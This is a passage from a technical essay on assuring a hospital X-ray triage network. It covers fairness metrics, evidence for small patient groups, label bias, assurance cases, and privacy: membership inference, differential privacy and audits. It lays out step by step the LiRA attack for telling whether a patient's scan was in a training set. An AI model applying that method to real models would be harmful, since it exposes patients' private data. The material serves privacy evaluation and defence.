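The last factor is 1/9 for the older patients and 1/24 for the younger ones. If urgent patients score 0.7 on average in both groups, routine patients must average 0.033 among the older patients and about 0.013 among the younger ones. These two routine averages can be equal only if the network is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0) or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a network can almost satisfy all the conditions only if it is almost perfect or the groups have almost equal base rates.

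The same thing happens with plain queue labels. Suppose the network catches 90 percent of urgent scans in both groups, and its urgent label is right half the time in both. (The hospital would reject such a network, but the numbers are round.)

| Per 1,000 patients | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans | 100 | 40 |
| Urgent scans caught | 90 | 36 |
| False alarms | 90 | 36 |
| False alarms as a share of routine scans | 10% | 3.75% |

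An older patient with a routine scan is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a younger one. If the false alarm rate for younger patients rose to 10 percent and the network caught no more of their urgent scans, they would have 96 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The urgent label would then be right for 27 percent of the younger patients who received it, compared with 50 percent of the older ones.

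Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up. The choice is easier for the X-ray network than it was for the courts, because a false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time, while a missed case can be fatal. The hospital can tolerate unequal false alarm rates between groups and concentrate on misses.

The safety case must still specify which measure to equalise. A group's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is its base rate of urgent scans multiplied by the share of those scans that the network misses. If the network misses 1 urgent scan in 50 in both groups, the pfd is 0.002 for older patients and 0.0008 for younger ones. If a sixth of the patients are older, the overall pfd is exactly the permitted 0.001. The miss rate, which is the error rate that matters most, is the same for both groups, but an older patient's scan is two and a half times as likely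 to end in a dangerous failure.

### Unequal errors hidden in an average

All of these definitions except individual fairness depend on the labels or the shares sent to each queue, and none of them can show whether the labels are right. The network may be unfair because it is wrong more often about one group than another, or because its outputs match labels that are unfair to a group. Measuring reliability separately for each group reveals unequal error, but detecting unfair labels requires different evidence.

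The overall pfd is an average of the groups' pfds, weighted by each group's share of the scans. Suppose 95 percent of scans come from patients for whom the pfd is 0.0005, and 5 percent from a minority for whom it is 0.01:

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000975

The network meets the hospital's limit of 0.001, but minority patients face 20 times the risk that other patients do. If 5 percent of scans in each group are urgent, the network misses 1 urgent scan in 100 from the majority and 1 in 5 from the minority. The minority makes up 1 in 20 patients but suffers slightly more than half of the failures.

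Smaller groups can fare even worse without anyone noticing. If a group supplies 1 percent of the scans, the network could miss every urgent scan from that group and add only 0.0005 to the overall pfd.

The average pfd also depends on who comes to the hospital. If the minority's share of patients doubled to 10 percent, perhaps because a clinic closed nearby, the overall pfd would rise to 0.00145 and the network would fail its requirement.

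The simplest remedy is to apply the limit of 0.001 to every group. Requiring equal pfds instead would allow a vendor to let the majority's pfd rise to 0.01 to match the other group's, which would harm most patients and help nobody. The limit does allow inequality, since two groups with pfds of 0.0009 and 0.00001 would both meet it though one would face 90 times the risk of the other. For a safety case, the limit still seems the better claim to start with, because it keeps each patient's risk below a stated level. The hospital would have to decide separately whether a ninetyfold difference below the limit is acceptable.

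### How much evidence a small group supplies

Showing that the network meets a limit for every group requires evidence from every group. Only about 150 of the 3,000 failure-free scans in the hospital's record come from the minority. Suppose the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 10,000, both for the whole hospital and for the minority. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) raises that confidence to 99.3 percent for the whole hospital, but only to 91 percent for the minority.

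To collect 3,000 failure-free scans from the minority, the hospital would have to process about 60,000 scans in total. At 200 a day, that takes 300 days instead of 15.

The short record is weak evidence. Only seven or eight of the 150 scans would be urgent, so a network that misses 1 in 5 urgent scans on average would still have a 22 percent chance of a record with no misses.

Starting at 90 percent confidence may also be unjustified for the minority. Much of the prior confidence comes from development, and developers usually have fewer examples from a small group. If a verification tool proves that outputs are stable around each training scan, it will probably leave more of the minority's scans uncovered. An assessor who started at 50 percent would reach only 53 percent after 150 clean scans. Reaching 99.3 percent would take about 5,400 clean scans, all from the minority. To get that many,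 the hospital would have to process some 109,000 scans in total, which is about 18 months of work.

The prior makes an even larger difference for self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far a fleet must drive without a fatality to support 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. A company that starts out 90 percent confident that its cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, while one that starts out only 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million.

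After a failure in a small group, it is hard to regain confidence in the system's reliability for that group. In the reliability problem that Salako and Muhammad studied, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) required roughly ten times as many demands as a conventional prior when the record included a few failures.

The hospital could obtain 3,000 scans of minority patients from archives or other hospitals, instead of waiting for patients to arrive in their natural proportions, and have radiologists check the network's answers. This would cut the number of scans needed by a factor of 20, but it requires the extra assumption that these scans are like those of the minority patients who will come to this hospital.

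The assessor's minimum confidence that every group meets the limit also falls as the number of groups grows. If the confidence is 0.993 for each of two groups, the assessor can be at least 0.985 confident that both meet the limit. With 20 groups, this minimum falls to about 0.85, unless the assessor can argue that the doubts about different groups overlap. Combining sex, age band and ethnicity soon produces 20 groups, and many of them will have far fewer than 150 scans.

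### Statistics for small groups

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, measured who ends up in these tiny groups in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. They grouped people who shared every recorded characteristic and found that 37 percent of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 percent of white people. Developers usually make a model more stable by merging such groups into larger ones, so the model applies the majority's patterns to people it has little data on.

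Bayesian estimation at least makes the lack of data visible. With a uniform prior, the estimated rate for a group with K events among N people is (K + 1)/(N + 2). When there are no failures, a plain percentage is zero regardless of the number of scans, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.0003 for 3,000 scans and 0.0066 for 150, which is more than six times the hospital's limit.

Measuring a gap precisely can require a surprisingly large amount of data. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a classifier that catches 95 percent of positive cases in one group and 90 percent in another. The smaller group made up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group was positive. They needed at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point. Precision is limited by the number of positive cases from the smaller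 group, which would make up only about 4 percent of the data.

Ji and colleagues therefore use unlabelled cases as well, which suits a hospital that has many scans but few that a radiologist has double-checked. They use the labelled cases to learn, for each group, how the network's reported probabilities relate to the true labels. They then correct the probabilities on the unlabelled cases and use them to estimate how often the network is right. On standard fairness datasets, this considerably reduced the error in the estimates.

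Ji and colleagues' method would help less with rare, dangerous failures. They prove that the error in the estimated gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. The gap in the X-ray example is 0.0095, so this bound is useful only if the calibration errors add up to much less than that. Checking calibration that precisely would take thousands of labels from the minority group. The method also assumes that the groups' corrections come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a group with little data depends partly on data from the others. That is sensible for estimation, but awkward in a safety case whose purpose is to find out whether the small group is different.

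Another approach tests whether a gap could be due to chance. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of comparing a gap with a fixed threshold such as 0.2, because this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They count favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which assumes the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve. Otherwise they start from a flat prior, update it on the four counts, draw many possible values of the gap and check whether zero falls within the central 95 percent of them.

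A group can be too small for any test to detect discrimination against it. If a system refuses 90 percent of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range of group sizes below such a limit a "no-power zone".

These tests put the burden of proof on whoever alleges discrimination. They start from the hypothesis that no gap exists, and with little data they usually fail to reject it. Suppose the assessor knows that the majority's pfd is 0.0005. If the minority's pfd were the same, the probability of at least one failure in the minority's 150 scans would be 7 percent, so a test at the usual 5 percent level would need two failures to reject the hypothesis. But if the minority's pfd were 0.01, twenty times the majority's, the network would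 produce fewer than two failures 56 percent of the time, and the test would miss the difference.

In a safety case, the hospital has to show that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the minority is below the limit, and a lack of data should count against that claim. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) treats a lack of data this way, which is why it supports only a weak claim about the minority.

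When the evidence is poor, a network can also decline to answer. O'Neill and Costello built a classifier that withholds a prediction when the data rule out both possible answers. Their example is 100 people with identical records, 50 of whom have the condition, so either answer for the whole group would be wrong about half of them. They object to the more usual method of withholding predictions when the network's confidence is low, because it withholds them most often for minorities. If the hospital sent scans without a prediction to the urgent queue, radiologists would at least see minority patients' scans sooner. O'Neill and Costello's method needs people with identical records, but no two X-rays are identical.

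### When the labels are unfair

Testing each group separately does not help if the labels are wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in an algorithm that American health systems widely used to choose patients for extra care. The care programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost.

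Cost partly reflects need, since sick people use more care, but it also reflects access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that because access is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities. White patients therefore run up higher costs and get higher scores.

Patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent qualified automatically for extra help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, black patients at that cut-off had 26 percent more chronic illnesses, on average, than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help recipients who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

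*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs, the task its developers had set, equally well for black and white patients. An auditor who compared accuracy by race would therefore have passed it if they used cost as the correct answer. Using illness instead would have revealed a failure of calibration, because the same score corresponded to different levels of illness in the two groups.

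The X-ray network that learned to leave one in five women with an urgent condition waiting has the same fault. Because it matches every label, its error rates are equal across groups and it is calibrated. It can meet both criteria because perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Biased labels are common in medicine. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) traces them to underdiagnosis, poor care and barriers that keep vulnerable people from seeing doctors. It warns that labels produced partly by software are especially likely to compound existing biases.

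The obvious fix is a better label. For the care programmes, that could be the number of active chronic conditions. For the X-ray network, radiologists could relabel the scans by clinical need without knowing the patient's sex. They might still underdiagnose women if the textbook signs of a disease come mostly from men, so the hospital should check some of their labels against what later happened to the patients.

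Researchers have also tried to detect bad labels without having good ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that outline objects in pictures, such as a patch of diseased skin. Annotators may draw looser outlines on some skin tones than on others. A network that learns to draw the same loose outlines will still score well on the usual measures of overlap, because they compare its outlines with the annotators'.

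In their audit, Parikh and colleagues train the network several times, each time leaving out part of the data, and use it to predict the labels for that part. They then find pixels where the network's confident prediction differs from the annotator's label. The confidence threshold for each label depends on the average probability that the network gives to pixels with that label. They compare the rate of these disagreements between groups and record whether the annotators' outlines tend to be too large or too small.

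The method works best when only some of a group's labels are wrong, or when the network can learn the correct pattern from another group. If a bias is consistent and the network can recognise the group, the network can learn the bias, and its outputs will then match the bad labels. The X-ray network trained on biased records reproduces its labels exactly, so this audit would find no contradictions. Parikh and colleagues describe their figures as proxies that may reflect the network's mistakes instead of the annotators'. They call the analysis exploratory for a set of skin images with only one outline each, because they cannot attribute a gap between skin tones to the labels alone.

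### Arguing for fairness in an assurance case

No single measurement covers both unequal errors and unfair labels, so several researchers use an assurance case to argue that a system is fair. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

They think statistical measures are useful but too narrow, and too easy to manipulate. A company whose hiring software favors men could simply add a rule that selects one woman for every man. It would then select equal numbers of men and women, but the software would be as biased as before. Researchers also tend to consider only the people a system makes predictions about. The clinicians who use a system in a hospital may also be treated unfairly, for example if the night shift has to deal with most of the false alarms.

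Kaas and colleagues also object that developers often check fairness only once, between finishing a system and releasing it, when they can only adjust the outputs. The developers of the cost-predicting algorithm would have needed to consider fairness earlier, when they chose what to predict. Kaas and colleagues therefore want the assurance case to include claims about every stage of a system's life, with reasons that outsiders can examine and dispute.

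*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) presents a fairness assurance case for FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors may act on these classifications, so a model that misreads news from poorer countries could steer money away from those countries.

The top claim is that FinBERT treats the Global North and the Global South fairly. Two strategies support it, one based on fairness between groups and the other on fairness to individuals. These strategies rely on claims about the data (for example, that news sources from both regions are represented), about the model (that its results are accurate across regions), and about its use (that analysts and regulators can give feedback). Software collects test results and documentation as evidence, so the team can update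 the case when the model changes.

FinBERT's reported accuracy was 0.88 on its original data but 0.57 on Indian financial news. Yet Sabuncuoglu and colleagues found no significant difference between groups when they tested for demographic parity, equalized odds and a weaker version of equalized odds called equal opportunity.

The drop in accuracy deserves more weight in that argument than the three tests, because one of the claims was that results are accurate across regions, and a model that does equally badly for every group in a dataset can pass all three. The drop does not prove regional bias, though, because people may have labelled the two datasets by different standards. To separate these explanations, the team would need news from both regions labelled by the same people.

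They also examined a report that new car registrations had fallen by 97 percent, which FinBERT classified as positive with complete confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the result, so they recorded a reliability problem rather than a fairness problem. That is reasonable for one sentence, but if FinBERT made such mistakes more often with Indian news, it would be a fairness problem too. Testing a single sentence could not reveal such a difference in error rates.

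The example is a walkthrough by the method's designers. It shows how much the structure of an assurance case leaves to the people who fill it in, but it does not test whether assurance cases make systems fairer. A fairness case for the X-ray network might contain the following claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The labels reflect clinical need | Radiologists relabel a sample without knowing patients' sex or ethnicity | What counts as urgent, and whose opinion settles it |
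| Every group's pfd is at most 0.001 | Separate records and CBI calculations | Which groups to count, and how sure to be about each |
| The queue does not depend on the sex recorded in the file | Staff change the entry and run the scan again | Whether sex is ever a good medical reason for a different queue |
| The remaining differences are acceptable | Consultation with patients and staff | Who speaks for the patients, and what to do if they disagree |

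Two honest teams could fill in the last column differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same network. An assurance case shows their choices so that a reviewer can object to them.

Finding objections can be partly automated. In Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues' *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2026), a program constructs arguments about how often members of a group succeed among similar cases, and about whether those cases are significant. A person can follow the resulting debate, but it still starts from the recorded outcomes.

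### Fairness and the four conditions

The Bayesian calculation needs a yes or no for each scan. It can be applied to a group's pfd, because each of the group's scans either ends in a dangerous failure or does not, but not to a gap between groups, which can't be observed in a single scan. The hospital can therefore use CBI for the claim that every group's pfd is under the limit, provided it collects enough scans from each group.

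Another yes-or-no test is to change the recorded sex, run the scan through the network again and see whether the output changes. It needs no radiologist and works on every scan, including routine ones, so the hospital could run 3,000 such tests overnight. But a network may infer a patient's sex from the image itself, and this test would not detect that.

Someone must also be able to observe each failure and know the patient's group. Many hospitals do not record ethnicity reliably, and collecting it reduces patients' privacy. Failures may be harder to notice in the groups that suffer most from them. For example, a patient who struggles to get an appointment is less likely to come back when a missed lung problem gets worse. If the hospital notices only one in ten of the minority's failures, 150 scans with no observed failure raise the confidence from 0.900 to only 0.901.

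The requirement that inputs come from ordinary use is easier to meet, because unfairness can occur without an attacker. But the scans must match the minority's own operational profile, and scans from another city may not.

A group's pfd is a property of the finished network, as the calculation requires, but the fairness of the labels depends on what the developers chose to count as correct. If the labels came from biased treatment records, the hospital would log every woman wrongly sent to the routine queue as a success, and each of those successes would raise the confidence calculated with CBI. To find the fault, someone has to compare the labels with the patients' actual medical needs.

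## Privacy: what a trained network reveals about its training data

The insurer in the earlier example used membership inference to find out that one person's X-ray was in the training set. Any classifier trained on health records carries the same risk, as De Cristofaro points out in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020).

Some of what a network reveals is not a leak in this sense. If the X-ray network has learned that a certain shadow usually means tuberculosis, anyone can use it to make a good guess about any patient with that shadow, including patients whose scans the vendor never had. No useful model can avoid this, so privacy claims usually concern the extra risk to people from having their own records in the training set.

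### A game between a model holder and an observer

Researchers measure that extra risk with a game, an idea they borrowed from cryptography. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collect the many versions of it. The basic one goes like this:

1. The model holder draws a training set at random from a population of scans and trains a network on it.
2. The holder flips a coin. On heads, the holder picks a scan from the training set. On tails, the holder draws a fresh scan from the same population.
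3. The observer receives this scan and access to the network, and knows what scans in the population look like.
4. The observer guesses which way the coin fell.

An observer who ignores the network wins half the time. The observer's advantage is 2 × (probability of winning) − 1, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for an observer who is always right.

The measured risk depends on how the scan is chosen and what access the observer has. Testing a random scan measures the risk to the average patient, while letting the observer choose measures the risk to whichever patient is easiest to expose. An observer with black-box access can only submit scans and read the outputs. One with white-box access also has the network's internal numbers, as someone would who had copied the file from a hospital computer.

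A patient may have contributed several scans. Salem and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concern all of a person's data, so an auditor may have to play the game with every scan of one patient at once, which makes the observer's task easier.

### From membership to the contents of a record

In attribute inference, the observer has part of a record and tries to infer the rest. Suppose the X-ray network also takes the patient's smoking history as an input. An insurer who has the scan and its correct label could enter "smoker" and "non-smoker" in turn and see which makes the network more confident in that label. A correct guess would not prove that the network had revealed its training data, because smoking damages lungs and a doctor might have guessed the same from the scan. Salem and colleagues therefore distinguish attacks on people in the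 training set from attacks on the wider population, and consider it debatable whether the second kind is a privacy risk at all.

In extraction, also called reconstruction, an observer tries to recover a whole training record. In the strictest version of the game, the observer knows every training record except one and tries to rebuild the missing one. Language models are obvious targets because they can reproduce a passage of their training text word for word. The X-ray network returns only a queue and a probability, so an observer has much less information from which to rebuild a record.

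Salem and colleagues show that resistance to the basic membership game does not guarantee resistance to reconstruction, partly because the two kinds of attacker start with different knowledge. A vendor who has tested only for membership inference should not claim that nobody can extract a scan.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The simplest membership attack works because training pushes a network towards high confidence on its training examples. The attacker submits a scan, reads the probability given to the correct label, and guesses that the scan was in the training set if that probability is high enough. But a scan that is easy to classify, such as one showing a completely collapsed lung, may get a probability of 0.9999 whether or not it was in the training set.

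*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) solves this by working out how a network would behave on each example with and without having trained on it. Its likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) has four steps.

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the model holder's and trains many "shadow" networks, half of them with the target example and half without it.
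2. The attacker runs the target through every shadow network and converts the probability p of the correct label to ln(p/(1 − p)). Raw probabilities bunch up just below 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the networks trained with the target and another to the values from those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the real network and calculates how much more likely its answer is under the first curve than under the second.

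The network returned 0.9999 for the insurer's X-ray, while similar scans get about 0.97. These convert to 9.2 and 3.5. Suppose the shadow networks trained without the scan give values centred on 3.5, those trained with it give values centred on 8.5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1.5. A value of 9.2 is then about 1,200 times as likely if the scan was in the training set. For the completely collapsed lung, both curves might be centred on 9.2, and the insurer would learn nothing from the same answer.

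The attack requires a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow networks for most of their experiments. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, took six minutes to train, so training all 256 takes about a day on one machine. The attacker does not need any of the model holder's data. The attack worked just as well when the attacker's dataset and the model holder's had no images in common, though it was weaker when the datasets came from different sources. A version that needs less computation trains only networks without the target example, so the attacker can train them before choosing that example.

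### Why an average hides the leak

Before the work of Carlini and colleagues, researchers mostly reported how often an attack was right across equal numbers of members and non-members of the training set. Carlini and colleagues use a convincing example to argue that this is the wrong measure. In it, one attack identifies a known 0.1 percent of people with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else, while another is right 50.05 percent of the time for everyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05 percent, but only the first can expose anyone.

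They recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it finds) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). The table shows three of the attacks they compared on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple confidence threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack aimed only at outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
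| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The simple attack has higher average accuracy than the older outlier attack but is useless in practice. In a similar test, it was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images it rated most likely to be in the training data. Its average accuracy came from ruling out some other images with certainty.

False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose the insurer holds 100,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 were in the vendor's training set. At LiRA's rates in the table, the insurer would correctly flag 84 patients and wrongly flag 99. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, LiRA found 2.2 percent of members on CIFAR-10. At those rates, the insurer would correctly flag 22 patients and wrongly flag about 1, making the list accurate enough to act on.

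The people on that list would be atypical. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to the training data, the attack detected them more easily than ordinary ones, and it detected deliberately mislabelled images even more easily. A patient with a rare deformity, or from a group with few scans in the training set, is therefore probably more exposed to the attack than most patients.

A vendor also can't rule out leakage by showing that the network does about as well on new scans as on training scans. Overfitted networks tended to leak more, but the attack identified a hundred times as many training examples in some networks as in others with the same gap between training and test accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack.

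### Attacks since 2021

Some later attacks need less computation. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit from Meta that includes LiRA and a newer method, which needs fewer shadow networks because it compares the target with many other examples. With only a few shadow networks on CIFAR-10, the newer method reached an AUC (the ranking score, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.567, against 0.530 for the version of LiRA that needs less computation.

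It is less clear how well membership inference works on large language models. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, review evidence that many apparent successes came from comparing older texts, which were in the training data, with newer texts that were not, so an attack could tell them apart by subject matter. The attacks mostly failed once researchers removed that difference. Extraction is easier to demonstrate because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual passage by chance. Melis and colleagues' toolkit includes extraction tests that try to make language models fill in masked personal details.

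### Differential privacy

All of these attacks work because one record can noticeably change the trained network. Differential privacy limits that change. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any collection of networks that the procedure might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

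Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the two training sets produce the same networks with nearly the same probabilities. The term δ allows a small additional difference. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, emphasises that the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, so it applies even to an insurer who already has the scan.

The usual way to achieve this with a neural network is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of scans, computes for each one the small adjustment to the network's internal numbers (its gradient) that would reduce the error, and applies the average. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* summarises DP-SGD as clipping the gradient and adding noise at every step. Clipping shrinks any scan's adjustment that exceeds a fixed size. Without it, one very unusual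 scan could change the network so much that no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect.

Suppose the size limit is 1, the batch has 1,000 scans, and the noise added to their total has a standard deviation of 1. One scan can move the total by at most 1, which the noise largely conceals, but a pattern common to the whole batch can move it by up to 1,000. The network can therefore learn what collapsed lungs have in common while retaining little about any particular patient, though the noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A little information still leaks at each step, and the final ε accounts for all the steps.

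### What a given ε rules out

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Choose S to be all the networks that would make an attacker say "member" about a certain scan. If the scan was in the training set, the probability that training produces such a network is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

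With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.0027, so no attacker can expect to find more than about 0.27 percent of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the right-hand side is nearly 3, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition to the attacker's "non-member" answers gives a slightly better limit, but it guarantees only that the attacker misses about 1 member in 3,000.

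| ε (with δ = 0.00001) | Most members found at 0.1% false positives | Most members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% |

LiRA found 8.4 and 2.2 percent of members at these two error rates on a network with no privacy protection. A guarantee of ε = 8 therefore allows more leakage than the attack achieved against an undefended network. Training with that much noise may still help, and Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that even procedures with meaningless guarantees can block their attack. But a vendor who relies on this protection should present it as an experimental result.

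A single pair of ε and δ can also make a procedure look less private than it is. The blog "Ted is writing things" describes a 2026 conference paper that recommends reporting a different number, μ, for many machine learning procedures. If μ = 1, detecting a member is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, one standard deviation apart, a single number came from. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent can then detect at most about 1.8 percent of members. The same guarantee written as a pair with δ = 0.00001 has an ε of about 4.4, and that pair alone guarantees only that the attacker detects at most about 8 percent.

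### Why a clean operating record is no help

Zhao and colleagues would treat privacy like reliability, forming a prior during development and updating it with operational data. Privacy suits this plan least of the three properties they add.

The calculation needs a yes or no for each input, but it is hard to say what would count as a single disclosure. The leak is the difference between how often the insurer says "member" about scans in the training set and how often the insurer says it about other scans. An insurer who said "member" about every scan would be right about every member but would have learned nothing, because both rates would be 100%. An auditor can score individual rounds of the membership game, but still has to compare the two rates at the end.

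The hospital also would not notice an attack. When the network misses a collapsed lung, the patient sometimes comes back and the hospital can learn of the error. But an insurer's query looks like any other, and an insurer with a copy of the network need not contact the hospital at all. A long record with no known disclosures therefore gives the assessor no additional confidence.

Ordinary use also hardly tests whether a network exposes its training data. The scans that arrive each day come from new examinations, so almost none were in the training set, and a network that exposed every training patient could process them all without incident. An attacker would submit old scans, choose the patients who are easiest to expose, and query the network with several versions of each scan. Carlini and colleagues raised LiRA's success from 5.6 to 8.4 percent by adding mirrored and slightly shifted copies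 of each image.

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. A procedure that published the entire training set with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise produced a blank network, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. In the unlucky case, it would still expose every patient's data. DP-SGD does not fail this badly, but its guarantee also covers all the networks that training might have produced, while the hospital's record comes from only one.

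The conditions for the calculation do not cover the fact that a disclosure cannot be undone. If the network misses a collapsed lung, the hospital can withdraw it and protect the next patient, but withdrawing it after a disclosure does not take the information back from the insurer. Anyone who kept a copy of the network can also try newer attacks on it, so a network that seems private today may not stay that way. For example, the confidence threshold was once a standard test, and it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

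The development half of the proposal works better, since a differential privacy proof is very strong development evidence. But the proof limits the attacker's success from the start, and operational data add nothing to it.

### What a proof covers

A proof of differential privacy is the only evidence here that applies to attacks nobody has invented yet, but it still has to establish the right property. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor guaranteeing that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and says that a lack of standards makes such claims hard to use. To address this, NIST finalised *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025.

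The guidelines arrange the factors to consider in a pyramid and list "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in implementing the mathematics in software. In the version of the pyramid that NIST published with the 2023 draft, ε is the small block at the top and exposure during data collection is the large one at the bottom. This arrangement makes sense because a small ε does not protect patients whose original scans are stored on an unprotected server.

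An assessor should also check what counts as one record. Suppose the vendor proves ε = 1 for each scan, but some patients contributed four scans. The ε for those patients can be as high as 4, and an attacker who looks for a patient rather than a single scan could identify up to 5.5 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. That is about 20 times the limit implied by ε = 1. The proof must also cover everything the vendor did with the data. If engineers trained fifty versions of the network and released the best, the privacy calculation must include that selection.

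The privacy guarantee also depends on the code. If a programmer forgets to clip some of the gradients, the theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the training procedure that was run.

### What an audit can find

An audit attacks the network and turns the result into a value of ε. Melis and colleagues rearrange the limit on the true-positive rate to get

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

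An audit gives a lower bound on ε. If a vendor claims ε = 1 and the audit gives a reliable value of 2, then either the proof or the code is wrong. If the audit gives 0.5, the true value could still be 1, or 8, because a better attack might have given a higher value.

How much an audit finds depends on the strength of the attack the auditor uses. Melis and colleagues ran two versions of LiRA against the same CIFAR-10 network. The version that needed less computation gave an ε of 1.11, and the full version, which still used only seven shadow networks, gave 2.37. Applying the formula to the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used 256 shadow networks against a different target network, gives an ε of about 4.4.

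The toolkit reports the upper end of a confidence interval, which is sensible for a warning but does not prove that the leakage is that large. For the newer attack that needs fewer shadow networks, the intervals ran from about −0.8 to 1.8 with one setting and −0.7 to 0.7 with another. The audit therefore could not distinguish some leakage from none at that threshold, although the AUC of 0.567 shows that the network did leak.

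Auditors can avoid training many networks by using "canaries", artificial records made for the test. They add each canary to the training set or leave it out at random, train one network, and guess which canaries were included. According to earlier work that Melis and colleagues describe, when δ = 0 the number of correct guesses out of m tends to be no higher than the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 this probability is 0.731. An auditor who guessed 800 canaries correctly out of 1,000 would be almost five standard deviations above the expected 731 and could reject the vendor's claim, though a lower score would not confirm it.

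### Who can measure false positives

All these calculations need a false-positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues show outsiders usually cannot measure. This rate is the probability that an attack would classify a record as a member of the training data if the model holder had trained without that record. Measuring it directly requires retraining the network many times without the record. A researcher who controls the training can do this, as can the X-ray vendor, but a hospital that bought the finished network can't.

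The attack's false-positive rate on other scans that were certainly not in the training set can differ from its rate on the scan in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network trained without a certain scan has an even chance, depending on randomness in training, of treating that scan as if it had been in the training set, while it treats all other outside scans normally. Tests on those other scans give a false-positive rate of zero, but the rate for the scan in question is one half.

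The comparison scans may also differ from the training scans in a way unrelated to whether they were used in training. If the hospital bought a new X-ray machine in January and used this year's scans as its non-members, the attack might only be detecting which machine took each scan.

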